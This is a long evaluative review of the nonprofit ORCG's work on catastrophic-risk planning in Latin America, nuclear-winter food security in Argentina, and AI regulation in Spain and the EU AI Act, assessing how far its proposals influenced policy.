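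ORCG had less of a claim to be filling a gap in biosecurity than in its work on food. *Biosecurity in the Americas*, from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, describes a research and training project in the same region that involves the counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States, an intergovernmental body with far better access to ministries than ORCG. START describes the terrorist threat to biosecurity in Latin America as relatively low, and regards national rules for laboratories as an essential step against accidents. A small organization could still contribute, perhaps by supplying data to such a project, but it had less reason to start its own program.

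### Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks

ORCG's broadest study, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, covers the 19 Latin American countries in the organization's territory. Its seven authors reviewed national disaster plans and institutions and cited interviews with about 20 named people, including disaster officials from the region, staff of international bodies and foreign specialists in catastrophic risk. The Global Challenges Foundation presented the report on its website on 24 January 2024.

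The main finding is that Latin American governments plan for familiar disasters. Countries on the Pacific coast prepare for earthquakes and volcanoes, and those in the Caribbean for hurricanes. Even after COVID-19, only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics in their risk-management plans, and only briefly. ORCG found no country whose plan included the risks of AI, and none with a specific plan for feeding people after a loss of sunlight. Costa Rica had a national emergency plan for cyberattacks, but only because hackers had attacked about thirty of its public institutions in 2022. The head of civil protection in Seville had described the same habit in Spain.

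ORCG attributes this partly to planners' bias toward familiar dangers, dangers inside their own borders and the near future. Politics adds to the problem, because a government pays for preparation now and may never get credit for it. ORCG also points out that the region has led on global dangers before. In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first large, densely populated region to ban nuclear weapons.

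ORCG makes 19 proposals, six general and 13 on particular risks. The first is for every country to adopt a standard, open method for assessing national risks. Officials would state how far ahead they are looking and how much less they count future harm, such as a death in 20 years, than the same harm today. They would also consider dangers that have not yet struck. To make somebody responsible, ORCG suggests that each ministry manage the catastrophic risks in its own field, a central office supervise the ministries, and an independent commission check the results.

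The Spanish officials interviewed in 2021 had little interest in hypothetical disasters, but an official who doubts that nuclear winter will ever happen could still accept a better method for comparing risks. If the method is good, officials who use it will assess nuclear winter as fairly as any other risk.

The proposals on particular risks mostly extend the team's earlier work. On disease, they repeat much of the advice to Guatemala and add preparation exercises for bioterrorism and engineered pandemics. On food, they include keeping trade open between neighbours during a crisis, developing a seaweed industry in advance, and providing subsidies so that poor people can afford to eat. Under the AI proposals, each country would have a plan, a responsible institution and monitoring of AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid.

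The range is impressive, but most of the proposals are the same for all 19 countries. Uruguay has 3.5 million people and one of the lowest disaster risks in the region, while Colombia has more than 50 million and the highest score in the report's comparison. In its theory of change, ORCG warns that generic recommendations can be ineffective or counterproductive if they ignore local conditions. The regional report can introduce officials to the subject, but a ministry would need something more specific to act.

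ORCG published a new edition later in 2024, with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. Zedillo is a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded to work for peace and human rights. ORCG says the edition drew significant media attention. A former president can get access to people whom a young nonprofit cannot reach, so having Zedillo write the prologue was a sensible way to work on the first step of the theory of change. ORCG did not report in the recap that any government had changed a plan because of the edition.

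### A reader's objections

One EA Forum reader posted a long and fairly critical review of the regional report, having already e-mailed similar comments to the authors. The reader thought the report would be useful but defined global catastrophic risk too broadly, since the definition could include the 2008 financial crisis. The report narrows its scope to AI, biological risks and loss of sunlight, but then spends many pages on insurance and preparing for local disasters. The reader asked why, if those topics belonged, the report left out armed conflict, extreme global warming and other dangers that could set off further crises.

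ORCG lists climate change and nuclear war among global catastrophic risks, but says it chose three subjects that scientists and politicians had generally neglected. That is a fair reason to leave out climate change, which already has its own ministries and treaties. ORCG includes nuclear war as a possible cause of lost sunlight, but says little about preventing it or about conventional war.

The reader had a good historical point about warming. The report's example of lost sunlight is the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which led to the "year without a summer". By the reader's figures, the eruption killed no more than 250,000 people, while the droughts and famines linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, killed 30 to 50 million in 1876–79. The Grande Seca, a drought in Brazil, was part of that disaster. Extreme weather has therefore killed on a catastrophic scale in Latin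 America itself, and the report would have been more persuasive there if it had used this example.

The complaint about local disasters is partly right. ORCG had to describe the existing systems, because any plan for a pandemic or a nuclear winter would have to use them, but it sometimes blurs the distinction between local disasters and global catastrophic risks. In the summary, it writes of the region's high exposure to global catastrophic risks. Later it cites an index that gives Latin America the third-lowest level of such risk of any region, after Europe and North America, and explains that the region is exposed to many more localized disasters. The high exposure seems to be mainly to earthquakes, storms and floods.

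The reader was clearly right about insurance. ORCG proposes a program to cover threats that could harm most of humanity, with reinsurance to spread the losses and the state as guarantor above a certain limit. Insurance works when a few members of a large group suffer a loss and the others can pay. After an earthquake in Chile, investors elsewhere still have money, but after a nuclear winter nearly everyone would make a claim at once. The reader also worried that insured people take more risks, such as building in dangerous places. ORCG's proposal to charge higher premiums where the danger is greater would help with this, but not with the problem of simultaneous claims. Its separate idea of an international fund to prepare for catastrophes makes more sense, since countries could spend the money beforehand.

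The reader found the treatment of the largest countries too thin. Brazil and Mexico have over half the region's people and about three-quarters of its economic output, but the appendix of national initiatives had nothing on Brazil. Brazil is also missing from the report's table of national disaster plans. The estimate of $20 billion a year in disaster damage came from a 2002 publication. The reader compared this with Brazilian municipalities' estimate of about $80 billion over a decade in Brazil alone.

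The authors did not reply to the review on the forum, where it is the only comment under the report, but they may have answered by e-mail. The English edition still has the old damage figure, and ORCG mentioned only the prologue when describing the new edition's contents. Their later plan for a Brazilian project at least dealt with the largest omission.

### The OECD and the later projects

From 2024, ORCG's risk-management work focused increasingly on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on common policy standards. ORCG began writing a handbook to help governments apply the OECD's framework for managing emerging critical risks, which include new kinds of pandemic and dangers from advanced AI. In its emergency appeal of spring 2025, ORCG reported working with the delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica.

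ORCG offered to run workshops on future risks, help officials rank their priorities, hold simulation exercises and write plans that governments could adapt as conditions changed. All of this depended on new donations. So far only ORCG has described the cooperation, and it has not said what the delegations agreed to do.

This was nevertheless a better strategy than publishing another regional report. OECD governments have some reason to take the organization's framework seriously, so ORCG would not have to start from scratch in persuading officials that unfamiliar risks matter. It could concentrate on the weak fourth step. Officials could test their plan in an exercise, and several countries could use the same handbook. The main limitation is that few Latin American countries are OECD members. Argentina, Brazil and Guatemala are not, although Argentina and Brazil have applied to join.

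The same appeal included two other projects. In Brazil, ORCG saw a chance to get loss of sunlight into the national risk register, along with a plan for responding to it. In Mexico, it wanted to hold a biosecurity workshop with a partner, IBSEN, and produce free training materials, work that would have followed naturally from the survey.

ORCG had also held a conference on global catastrophic risks with the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (UNAM), one of Latin America's leading universities, and listed a joint book as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the book has appeared, or what happened to the workshop and the Brazilian campaign. ORCG's known output from 2025 and 2026 is mostly on AI.

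### Four lines of work for a small team

By the end of 2023, ORCG counted four reports, four academic articles and three policy notes from about nine months of work, which is a lot for a new team of its size. There was also a good case for starting broadly. Nobody knew which officials would be interested, and a team that worked only on food would have missed the negotiations on the AI Act. Covering several subjects also let the organization approach more than one kind of funder.

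The theory of change depends on years of contact with the same officials, so the staff have to start again with every new subject in a new country. By 2025 the organization had worked on or proposed projects in Argentina, Guatemala, Spain, Brazil and Mexico, and with several OECD delegations. Each country had its own ministries and political calendar. The staff could write a report on Guatemala in a few months, but could not also spend the next two years visiting its health ministry.

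Four lines of work were probably right for the first year but too many after it. Biosecurity was the best candidate to drop as a separate line, because the team had little in-house expertise and larger organizations were already active in the field. The team could have covered pandemics within its work on national risk plans, and done the same with food outside Argentina. That would have left two main lines, AI and risk management, and more time for each government.

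## Getting nuclear winter into Argentina's disaster plan

ORCG's best-known policy result is a chapter on extreme food catastrophes that it says it contributed to Argentina's disaster planning. But the national plan Argentina adopted in April 2026 has no section on nuclear winter or any other loss of sunlight. It is less clear whether any draft included the subject and, if so, when it was removed.

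### The food report

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Seguridad alimentaria en Argentina* (2023) came out at the end of April, eight weeks after the founders introduced their staff. The team wrote it with ALLFED, García's other employer, which had a computer model of the food supply. The staff reviewed the literature and held 11 interviews with experts and with representatives of Argentina's risk-management system. They compared Latin American countries by how much food each could grow in a nuclear winter, how well its supply chains would hold up, and how stable and effective its government was. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile did best, and the team chose Argentina because it could produce the most food.

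*Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis et al., 2024), a journal article that grew out of the report, models a catastrophe that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. If Argentina kept raising animals and making biofuel as it does now, people would have about 1,500 kilocalories a day each, roughly 71 per cent of the 2,100 they need. Giving people the crops now used for feed and biofuel would raise this to about 7,800. Hardier crops, seaweed and industrial foods, such as sugar made in converted paper mills, would add more. In the most ambitious scenario, Argentina also nearly doubles its cropland in three years, from 37 million to 72 million hectares, and covers all its irrigated land with simple greenhouses. It would then produce about 14,000 kilocalories per person a day, enough for almost 300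 million people but half of what it grows today, counting crops used for feed and biofuel.

Most of the benefit to Argentines comes from people eating the feed crops. This would leave the country with more than three times the food it needs, so the greenhouses and seaweed matter mainly for exports. Argentina could therefore protect its own population with a fairly simple plan to slaughter most of the herds early, stop making biofuel and ration the grain. This would be hard to propose in a country so attached to beef, but it needs no new technology.

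The higher figures are best read as technical potential. The model assumes that everyone gets an equal share of the food, and the greenhouse proposal the team drew on would require expanding the covered area about 360-fold in two years. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues separately estimate what more cropland could produce, assuming that difficult land would yield as much as good land. They acknowledge this assumption, and also that nobody can guarantee trade during such a crisis or cooperation among Argentina's provinces, which have their own constitutions and laws.

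Smaller wars would hardly threaten Argentina's own food supply, according to estimates by Xia and colleagues that the article reproduces. With 16 million tonnes of soot, Argentina's production of the main crops and sea fish would be 7.4 per cent higher than normal in the second year. With 47 million tonnes it would be about a third lower, but nobody would starve. Even with 150 million tonnes, Xia and colleagues estimate 1.2 million deaths from hunger in Argentina if the country kept its livestock and did not trade, and none if half the animal feed went to people. The estimate of 1.2 million deaths is hard to reconcile with the other finding, that food would run more than a quarter short, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.

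On either estimate, Argentina is attractive mainly because it could feed other countries. As with disease detection in Guatemala, much of the benefit would go abroad, though an Argentine government might value the income and influence from food exports.

### An official's invitation

The team announced the report on the EA Forum in *Food security in Argentina* and invited readers to sign up for a presentation of the findings on 8 May 2023. It is unclear how many Argentine officials attended, though the team had already interviewed some.

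The best evidence of official interest is a prologue that Silvia La Ruffa added to the report in June. She was executive secretary of the Sistema Nacional para la Gestión Integral del Riesgo y la Protección Civil (SINAGIR), which coordinates disaster work among the national government, the provinces and outside groups. La Ruffa wrote that 19 technical commissions were drafting a national plan for 2024–2030, which would also incorporate proposals from a public consultation in late 2022. Because loss of sunlight was outside the plan's scope, she invited the organization to join RAGIR, the official register of associations for risk management, and through it a council that represents civil society in SINAGIR. She hoped the organization's recommendations could inform the new plan.

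La Ruffa's response was more open than those the founders had received from civil-protection officials in Spain. She offered a place on an advisory council and expressed a hope, but she did not promise a section in the plan.

The timing helped a great deal, because Argentina's first national plan ran from 2018 to 2023 and officials had to write a new one just as the report appeared. The law already let outside groups take part in the planning, and the team could give officials a finished text in Spanish that named the Argentine offices able to act on it. ALLFED's model was also essential, because the new staff could not have built one in two months.

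Some of this was probably luck, since the team says it chose Argentina for its harvests and institutions and does not mention the plan's timetable. By August 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had started studying risk management across Latin America, partly in the hope of finding other countries that were about to update their five-year plans.

### From a section in the plan to a chapter in a manual

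The organization's description of the result changed during 2023. In its funding appeal of 1 August, it said it had joined RAGIR and been invited to write an entry on loss of sunlight for the national plan. It added that the plan would "consequently be the world's first" with a section on the subject. La Ruffa's prologue makes the first two claims quite believable. The third was a prediction, since 19 commissions were still writing the plan and the government had not yet approved it.

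ORCG claimed less in its recap of 14 December. It wrote that it had supported the drafting of the plan, and that a chapter on extreme food catastrophes was now in the working manual of the Information and Risk Scenarios Commission (Technical Commission No. 7). It no longer mentioned a section in the plan itself or a world first.

The difference matters because a commission's working manual is presumably material its members can use or ignore, while the national plan is a public document that a minister approves and that sets the system's goals for several years. ORCG did not reproduce the chapter in its recap, so the chapter's proposals are unknown, though it most likely condensed the April report. ORCG is also the only known source for the chapter's inclusion.

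Even so, getting the chapter into the manual would be a good result for a team in its first year. The scenarios commission was a sensible place for it, because other officials can only plan for a disaster once somebody has described it to them. But ORCG counted the result too early. It listed the Argentine contribution in its theory of change under the heading of harvesting the fruits of its work, and cited it as evidence of concrete impact, when Argentina did not yet have a new plan.

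### The plan that Argentina adopted

Javier Milei became president on 10 December 2023, four days before ORCG published the recap. His government reorganized the ministries, and SINAGIR's executive secretariat revised the draft plan to match. It changed the list of bodies involved and merged subjects to make the commissions more efficient. Ten of the 19 commissions La Ruffa had counted remained. Her role as executive secretary now belongs to the head of the Agencia Federal de Emergencias, the federal emergency agency.

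The work took much longer than planned. According to the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026), the national council for risk management received the plan on 7 August 2025. The security minister, Alejandra Monteoliva, approved it on 14 April 2026, more than two years after the first plan expired. By then it covered 2025–2029 instead of 2024–2030.

The Argentine government's 67-page *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) has ten themes. Seven are hazards: extreme weather and floods, landslides, volcanoes, earthquakes, technological accidents, fires and droughts. The other three are the economy, resilient communities, and a combined theme of communication, education, information and risk scenarios. None of the themes covers a sudden loss of sunlight, and the plan never mentions nuclear winter.

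The passages closest to nuclear winter are about volcanoes. Argentina has 39 active volcanoes on its mainland, and an eruption could affect more than 1.2 million people, mainly through falling ash. The government lists ash that stays in the atmosphere as an indirect hazard, but it discusses ash as a danger to aircraft, farms and nearby towns, and does not consider an eruption large enough to cool the planet. It mentions nuclear dangers only in connection with power stations, research centres and other sites that use radioactive material. El Cronista's newspaper article *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) fairly described the document as a plan against floods, fires and droughts.

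ORCG's chapter had gone to the commission on information and risk scenarios, which now seems to be part of a larger commission that also handles communication and education. None of the larger commission's 17 specific objectives mentions food, though one is to produce regular risk maps and scenarios for officials, which could in principle include a collapse of harvests. The chapter may still be in the commission's files, but an official would have little reason to look for it there.

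The section may be missing because the new government removed it when it merged the commissions, or because the text never got further than the manual. The second explanation seems more likely, since ORCG had already stopped mentioning a section by mid-December 2023, when Milei had been in office for less than a week and could hardly have revised the plan. A draft of the plan from the last months of the previous government would settle the question.

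IICA's *National Disaster Risk Reduction Plan*, an entry on the agricultural institute's website, can easily mislead readers who check the 2023 claim today. It still gives the plan's period as 2024–2030, as if the draft that ORCG worked on had come into force.

### How much a section would have been worth

A 2017 decree gives the national plan some legal weight by requiring SINAGIR to follow the guidelines and goals in it and in the yearly programs based on it. The technical commissions have to carry out the objectives, and the executive secretariat monitors them. A section on loss of sunlight would therefore have made someone responsible for the subject, which a chapter in a working manual does not do.

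However, the duties are loosely defined. Many of the plan's objectives are to promote, strengthen or evaluate something, and the provinces get only recommendations. The government aims for every province to join the system by 2029, which suggests that some had not joined when it set that goal.

Funding is also uncertain. The law created a prevention fund, which according to the plan could pay for SINAGIR-approved projects from provinces that have joined. The government abolished a second fund, for emergencies, by decree in 2024. A province that wanted to stockpile seed for a nuclear winter would have had to compete for money with flood defences, and floods make up 60 per cent of Argentina's disasters.

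Drought, which also threatens harvests, did get its own commission. The agriculture ministry's office for monitoring farm emergencies, OMEGA, joined the system's scientific network in 2014. Specialists agreed on a first protocol for sharing drought information in 2015 and formed a national monitoring group in 2018, which publishes a monthly report. When officials created the commission in 2022, several institutions had already worked together for years and the country was in the middle of a three-year drought. For loss of sunlight, there was only one outside report and an interested official.

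The drought commission may also be the best way to get nuclear winter back into the plan. OMEGA was one of its two coordinators, and in 2023 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had named it among the offices that could write a response plan for loss of sunlight. OMEGA's staff already track failing crops and hungry cattle, so they could extend an existing procedure to a much larger shock without having to accept a new category of risk.

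The government has proposed to publish a progress report on the plan in 2026–2027 and to carry out a final review in 2029, when it writes the next plan. ORCG would have to find new contacts for either, but it would have a published article to show them, which it lacked in 2023.

### The exercise, Brazil and Uruguay

ORCG next proposed a tabletop exercise for Argentina, in which officials would talk through their response to an imagined disaster. In its November 2024 appeal, ORCG asked for 55,000 to 85,000, presumably in US dollars, to run one on loss of sunlight with Argentine decision-makers. It wanted them to be able to respond quickly, and thought it could adapt the exercise for other countries. It described the project as a continuation of the food report and did not mention the national plan.

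There is no sign that the exercise took place. It would have been a good way to protect the earlier work, because people who had spent a day deciding whom to feed first might have remembered it in their next jobs, even if their office closed and the text was lost. An exercise in early 2025 might also have persuaded the new officials to add a paragraph to the plan, which the national council did not receive until August that year.

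In the same appeal, ORCG asked for 40,000 to 60,000 for a report on Brazil's food supply after a loss of sunlight. It argued that Brazil could be fundamental to feeding Latin America and that this might save hundreds of millions of lives. That is plausible given the size of Brazilian agriculture, but ORCG did not give a calculation like the one for Argentina. The report has no known result, and neither does the later campaign over Brazil's risk register.

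Uruguay got less attention, even though it had been on the 2023 shortlist. The November 2024 appeal included no Uruguayan project. Uruguay would have been a natural place to copy an Argentine policy, but Argentina still didn't have one by 2026.

Others may take up the work. ALLFED set up its own policy team in 2024, and one of the team's tasks is to choose countries for plans to respond to a loss of sunlight. ALLFED already has a model of Argentina's food supply.

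## Influencing AI rules in Spain and the European Union

The team's good timing in Argentina, where officials were just starting a new disaster plan, was apparently luck, but in Spain it could foresee the chance to influence AI rules. In June 2022, the Spanish government and the European Commission had presented the first regulatory sandbox for the EU's AI Act, a supervised trial in which companies would apply the planned rules to their own products while officials learned how to enforce them. Spain was also due to chair the EU Council, where the member governments negotiate, during the final talks on the law.

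In *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, published in the spring of 2023, the team said Spain was chosen mainly because its authorities were eager. Spain was the first country to create a supervisory agency for the Act, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). It had also run a financial technology sandbox that attracted 67 projects. The AI sandbox had a budget of about €4.3 million and would last roughly three years. The team hoped that other member states would copy whatever worked. Companies might then follow the European rules elsewhere too, since selling one version of a product is often easier than selling several. Researchers call this the Brussels effect.

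### What the team wanted Spain to try out

The team wanted Spain to use the trial for four measures that went beyond the draft law. Independent auditors would examine companies and their models. Developers would inform the authorities when they used more than a certain amount of computing power to build a model. Professionals would attack AI systems to find their weaknesses before criminals did, a practice called red teaming. The authorities would record serious incidents in a database so that developers could learn from each other's failures. The team expected these measures to be feasible soon and relatively cheap, but gave no figures.

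One EA Forum reader found the plan exciting but thought the Act somewhat irrelevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. The objection was fair at the time, because the Commission's draft sorted AI systems mostly by use, such as hiring or border control, and a general model like GPT-4 has no single use.

The team's next publication, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023), dealt with this problem. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales presented it online on 23 June. One of the report's nine recommendations was to bring foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, explicitly into the law. Officials would also search the planned EU register of AI systems for any model that had taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer of such a model would register it at least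 three months before selling it in the EU and would pay for an outside audit. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, had suggested the three-month period in an interview.

The proposals were specific enough for an official to act on. As in Argentina, the team named the public bodies that could carry out most of the work. AESIA would receive the audit results, and the national accreditation body could coordinate the auditors. The digital ministry's AI department would write a surveillance plan for harmful products already in use, modelled on Spain's existing plan for telecommunications equipment.

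But the sandbox was a poor place to try the measures for the most powerful models. The team estimated that only GPT-4 was above the 10²⁵ line and acknowledged that Europe had no training projects on the American or Chinese scale. Toni Lorente of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, warned in an interview that the lessons might not apply to general-purpose AI unless such systems took part. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a former member of the Spanish government's advisory council on AI, doubted the whole exercise because he thought testing rules that might still change could waste time and money.

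Spain approved the sandbox in November 2023, a month before the EU agreed on the law. The law firm Baker McKenzie called it a sort of "general rehearsal" for complying with the Act. According to Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act Regulatory Sandbox*, it was open to general-purpose systems and foundation models as well as high-risk systems, as Lorente and the team had wanted. But the government had already published a draft of the decree when the June report appeared, so the team may not have influenced that choice. Participants would assess their own compliance, although the team had put outside audits near the top of its list.

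### A line between ordinary and frontier models

ORCG's best claim to have influenced the law depends on the 10²⁵ figure, which refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. An auditor can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used (usually 30 to 40 per cent) and the training time. Ten thousand chips that can each do 300 trillion operations a second, running at 35 per cent of capacity, would take about 11 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and 110 days to reach 10²⁵.

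Guillem Bas, by then the organization's main author on AI, argued for this measure twice in the autumn of 2023. In October he addressed the negotiators in *RCG Position Paper*, and a few weeks later he followed it with a more technical note, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*. Computing power is easy to measure and hard to hide, since it needs buildings, electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Unlike a count of users, it also lets a regulator act before anyone has used the model.

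The measure also has weaknesses, most of which Bas listed. He cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power a language model needs for a given performance every 5 to 13 months. A fixed threshold therefore soon lets capable models through. A small, specialized model for discovering drugs can also be dangerous while using far less computing power than the threshold. Baeza-Yates had similarly said in his interview that a technology can do serious ethical harm however little computing it uses. Bas proposed starting with computing power, reviewing the threshold regularly and letting regulators add other tests later.

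In June the organization had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, but in both autumn papers Bas suggested starting at 10²⁴, ten times lower, without explaining the change. He listed nine models above the lower threshold, from companies including Google, Anthropic and Baidu. Only GPT-4 would have been above the higher one. In the second paper he also advised leaving any threshold out of the law and having the European Commission set it separately, so that it could keep up with the technology.

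### The final negotiations

The European Parliament's version of the law had already proposed duties for all foundation models, which some smaller companies found too burdensome. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise with three tiers. According to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and three AI companies, every foundation model would have to meet some transparency requirements and "very capable" ones would have to do more. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very many users. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked negotiators to drop that tier and warned against overlapping layers of strict duties.

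ORCG supported tiers, and argued that a law aimed at a handful of large developers could be stricter with them. The main opposition came from governments. Bareis (2023) reports that talks broke down on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. The negotiators reached a deal in December after a session that lasted 38 hours, according to The Diplomat in Spain (2024).

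The table compares the six requests in Bas's October paper with the final law.

| Subject | ORCG's request | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Start at 10²⁴ operations, with regulators setting the figure | Presumes high capability above 10²⁵; the figure is in the law, but the Commission can change it |
| Testing | Evaluations by independent experts | Developers must evaluate their models, but may do it themselves |
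| Risk management | Reduce risks to an acceptable level, with outside experts involved | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| After release | Monitor use, keep logs and prepare for emergencies | Developers must track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| AI Office | An independent body with its own legal personality | An office inside the European Commission |
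| Open-source models | No exemption for frontier models | No exemption for models with systemic risk |

The law covers all six subjects but leaves out the most demanding part of several of ORCG's requests. Developers can evaluate their own models, the AI Office is not independent, and the threshold, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, is ten times higher than Bas wanted. The law comes closest to ORCG's requests on open-source models, where Bas noted that both the Council's and the Parliament's drafts already contained much the same provisions.

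### How far ORCG can claim credit

In its theory of change, ORCG counted the adoption of its proposals by EU legislators among its main successes. Its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, is more careful, saying that the organization is pleased to have "contributed with information" to a formula that makes obligations depend on criteria such as computing power. The retrospective thanks the Spanish presidency and lists three ORCG papers, but does not identify an official who used them or a passage that changed because of them.

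The timing is some evidence that ORCG influenced the law. In June 2023, four months before the Spanish presidency circulated its tiers, ORCG proposed extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the law uses the same figure. But 10²⁵ was also the obvious round number for anyone who wanted to cover GPT-4 and few other models. If Spanish negotiators had been following ORCG's advice at the end of the negotiations, they would more likely have proposed 10²⁴ or no number at all.

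Others were making the same case. Bas said that earlier papers by other specialists had given the idea of tiers some momentum, and the American government chose a threshold of 10²⁶ for its own reporting rules that autumn. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had set out the views of the Future of Life Institute, a much larger nonprofit, three months before ORCG's paper, and Bas cited their work. Risto Uuk had also been one of the experts interviewed for the June report. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, named that institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now among the civil-society groups that wanted rules for such models. It did not name ORCG, but it was only giving examples, so the omission proves little.

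The best outside evidence is of contact with one legislator, Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament. He gave the team an interview and in September 2023 wrote a foreword for the Spanish edition of the report, *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), calling it an excellent step towards public awareness of AI's risks. Most of the foreword is about biometric surveillance, generative AI and education, and it does not mention computing thresholds or outside audits. He clearly valued the report, but there is no sign that he raised its main proposals in the negotiations.

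ORCG probably helped a little to make the popular idea of a computing threshold seem practical, especially to Spanish officials who could read about it in their own language. The law would very likely have contained a threshold without ORCG. Jaime Sevilla may have had more influence through Epoch, whose estimates of training compute Bas used throughout. In 2025 the Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study of this part of the Act by Erben, Negele and colleagues. Its fourth author, J. Sevilla, is presumably Jaime Sevilla.

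### The code of practice and the supercomputers

The Act leaves many details for later. For example, it requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but doesn't specify how. A code of practice for general-purpose AI fills some of these gaps, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. In 2024 ORCG joined several of the working groups that discussed the drafts, with funding from Longview Philanthropy. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final version was due by 2 May 2025 and had to suit models that did not yet exist. The final version was published that July.

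This was a good use of a small team's time. Once the politicians had agreed on the law, Germany and France could no longer block the idea of regulating these models, and the remaining questions were technical ones that Bas had already studied. The final code also calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, restoring part of what ORCG failed to get into the law. However, hundreds of companies, academics and nonprofits took part, and many of them wanted the same thing. ORCG's recap of 2024 gives no example of a sentence that its staff proposed and the drafters kept.

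The Act is still coming into force in stages. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

ORCG's other European project concerned public supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership, pools these machines across Europe, including MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. In the 2023 report, the team had focused partly on preventing their misuse. It wanted EuroHPC to examine risk management more closely when groups requested the largest allocations, and to cut off users who broke the conditions.

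A year later, *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) recommended using Europe's public supercomputers for socially beneficial applications, safety research and evaluations of AI models. It also proposed a pilot for a "CERN for AI", a shared public laboratory named after the European centre for particle physics. Independent researchers often cannot afford the computing power to study large models, so even a modest share of time on public machines could help them. Asking for that time is also simpler than asking for a new law, because EuroHPC already decides who uses its computers. ORCG reported contact with EuroHPC in 2024, but no change in how it allocates time is known to have followed.

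### Brussels, Madrid and Latin American capitals

Brussels has the most important AI rules of the three but the least need for another small nonprofit. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators were hearing from Google, European start-ups and several specialist groups that had followed the Act for years. Bas's technical note on thresholds was good, but officials could have got most of its content elsewhere. ORCG had an unusual advantage only until 31 December 2023, while Spain held the presidency and a Spanish contact could reach the people chairing the talks.

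Madrid is a better match for ORCG than Brussels. AESIA is a new agency with a lot to learn, and few organizations concerned with catastrophic risk know which Spanish office accredits auditors or inspects telecommunications equipment. ORCG named AESIA among the bodies it dealt with in 2024. The Spanish parliament is also still considering a bill on the use and governance of AI, which the lower house sent to its economic committee in June 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). A group with ORCG's experience could comment on a bill like this in detail and would have fewer competitors than in Brussels.

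ORCG has fewer competitors still in Latin America, but it has done less work on AI there. Torres and colleagues recorded that in 2023 it sent the United Nations technology envoy an unpublished paper on making global AI governance more democratic. In 2024 it reviewed the region's AI regulation and found that governments tended to sort AI systems by risk and borrow ideas from abroad. It thought they would struggle to apply the risk-based approach and to build strong institutions.

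ORCG also argued that Latin America could become important for AI governance worldwide because it has a strong diplomatic tradition and a good supply of technical talent, might attract data centres and pass influential laws, and could suffer large-scale harm from AI. These points are reasonable, but they are mostly about what could happen and are more useful for persuading a funder to care about the region than for helping a ministry decide what to do.

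The borrowing gives ORCG a more practical role. A country that copies the European law might also copy a threshold for frontier models that no local company will reach for years, while neglecting incident reports or AI in its electricity grid. Someone who had followed the European talks could save officials a lot of trouble by explaining in Spanish which parts to leave out. But the Latin American bodies that ORCG listed among its contacts for 2024 were mainly Mexican universities and Mexico's social security institute, none of which regulates AI. ORCG's staff would first have to meet the regulators.

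### From classifying risks to the AI Risk Explorer

The organization also tried to classify AI risks. Guillem Bas (credited under his full surname, Bas Graells), Tinoco Devia and colleagues reviewed 36 classifications of AI risks published since 2010. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for searching for and selecting studies so that others can check the choices. Their Spanish-language article, *Revisión sistemática de taxonomías de riesgos asociados a la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), appeared in a Colombian political-science journal.

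Most of the classifications concentrated on threats such as privacy and disinformation. Bas Graells and colleagues suggested that this was because such threats are concrete and researchers already have evidence of them. They called for more attention to emerging risks, better links between research on present and future harms, and more work on how AI could lead to a catastrophe. ORCG found that national disaster plans also favour dangers that people have already seen. Counting classifications measures how much attention risks receive, but it cannot show that the neglected ones are more likely or more serious.

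A larger team has since built a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 1,725 risks from 74 classifications and frameworks, about twice as many sources as the Colombian article used (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The team intends to keep it up to date. The Colombian article is still useful to readers of Spanish, but a researcher starting today would go to the MIT database first.

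In 2024, ORCG designed the AI Risk Explorer, a website meant to help policymakers and researchers make better decisions about AI by giving them good information in an accessible form. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $212,510 for the site and described its planned content as curated information on AI risk scenarios. Such a scenario might involve a criminal group using an AI model to find a weakness in a power company's software and then shutting down the grid.

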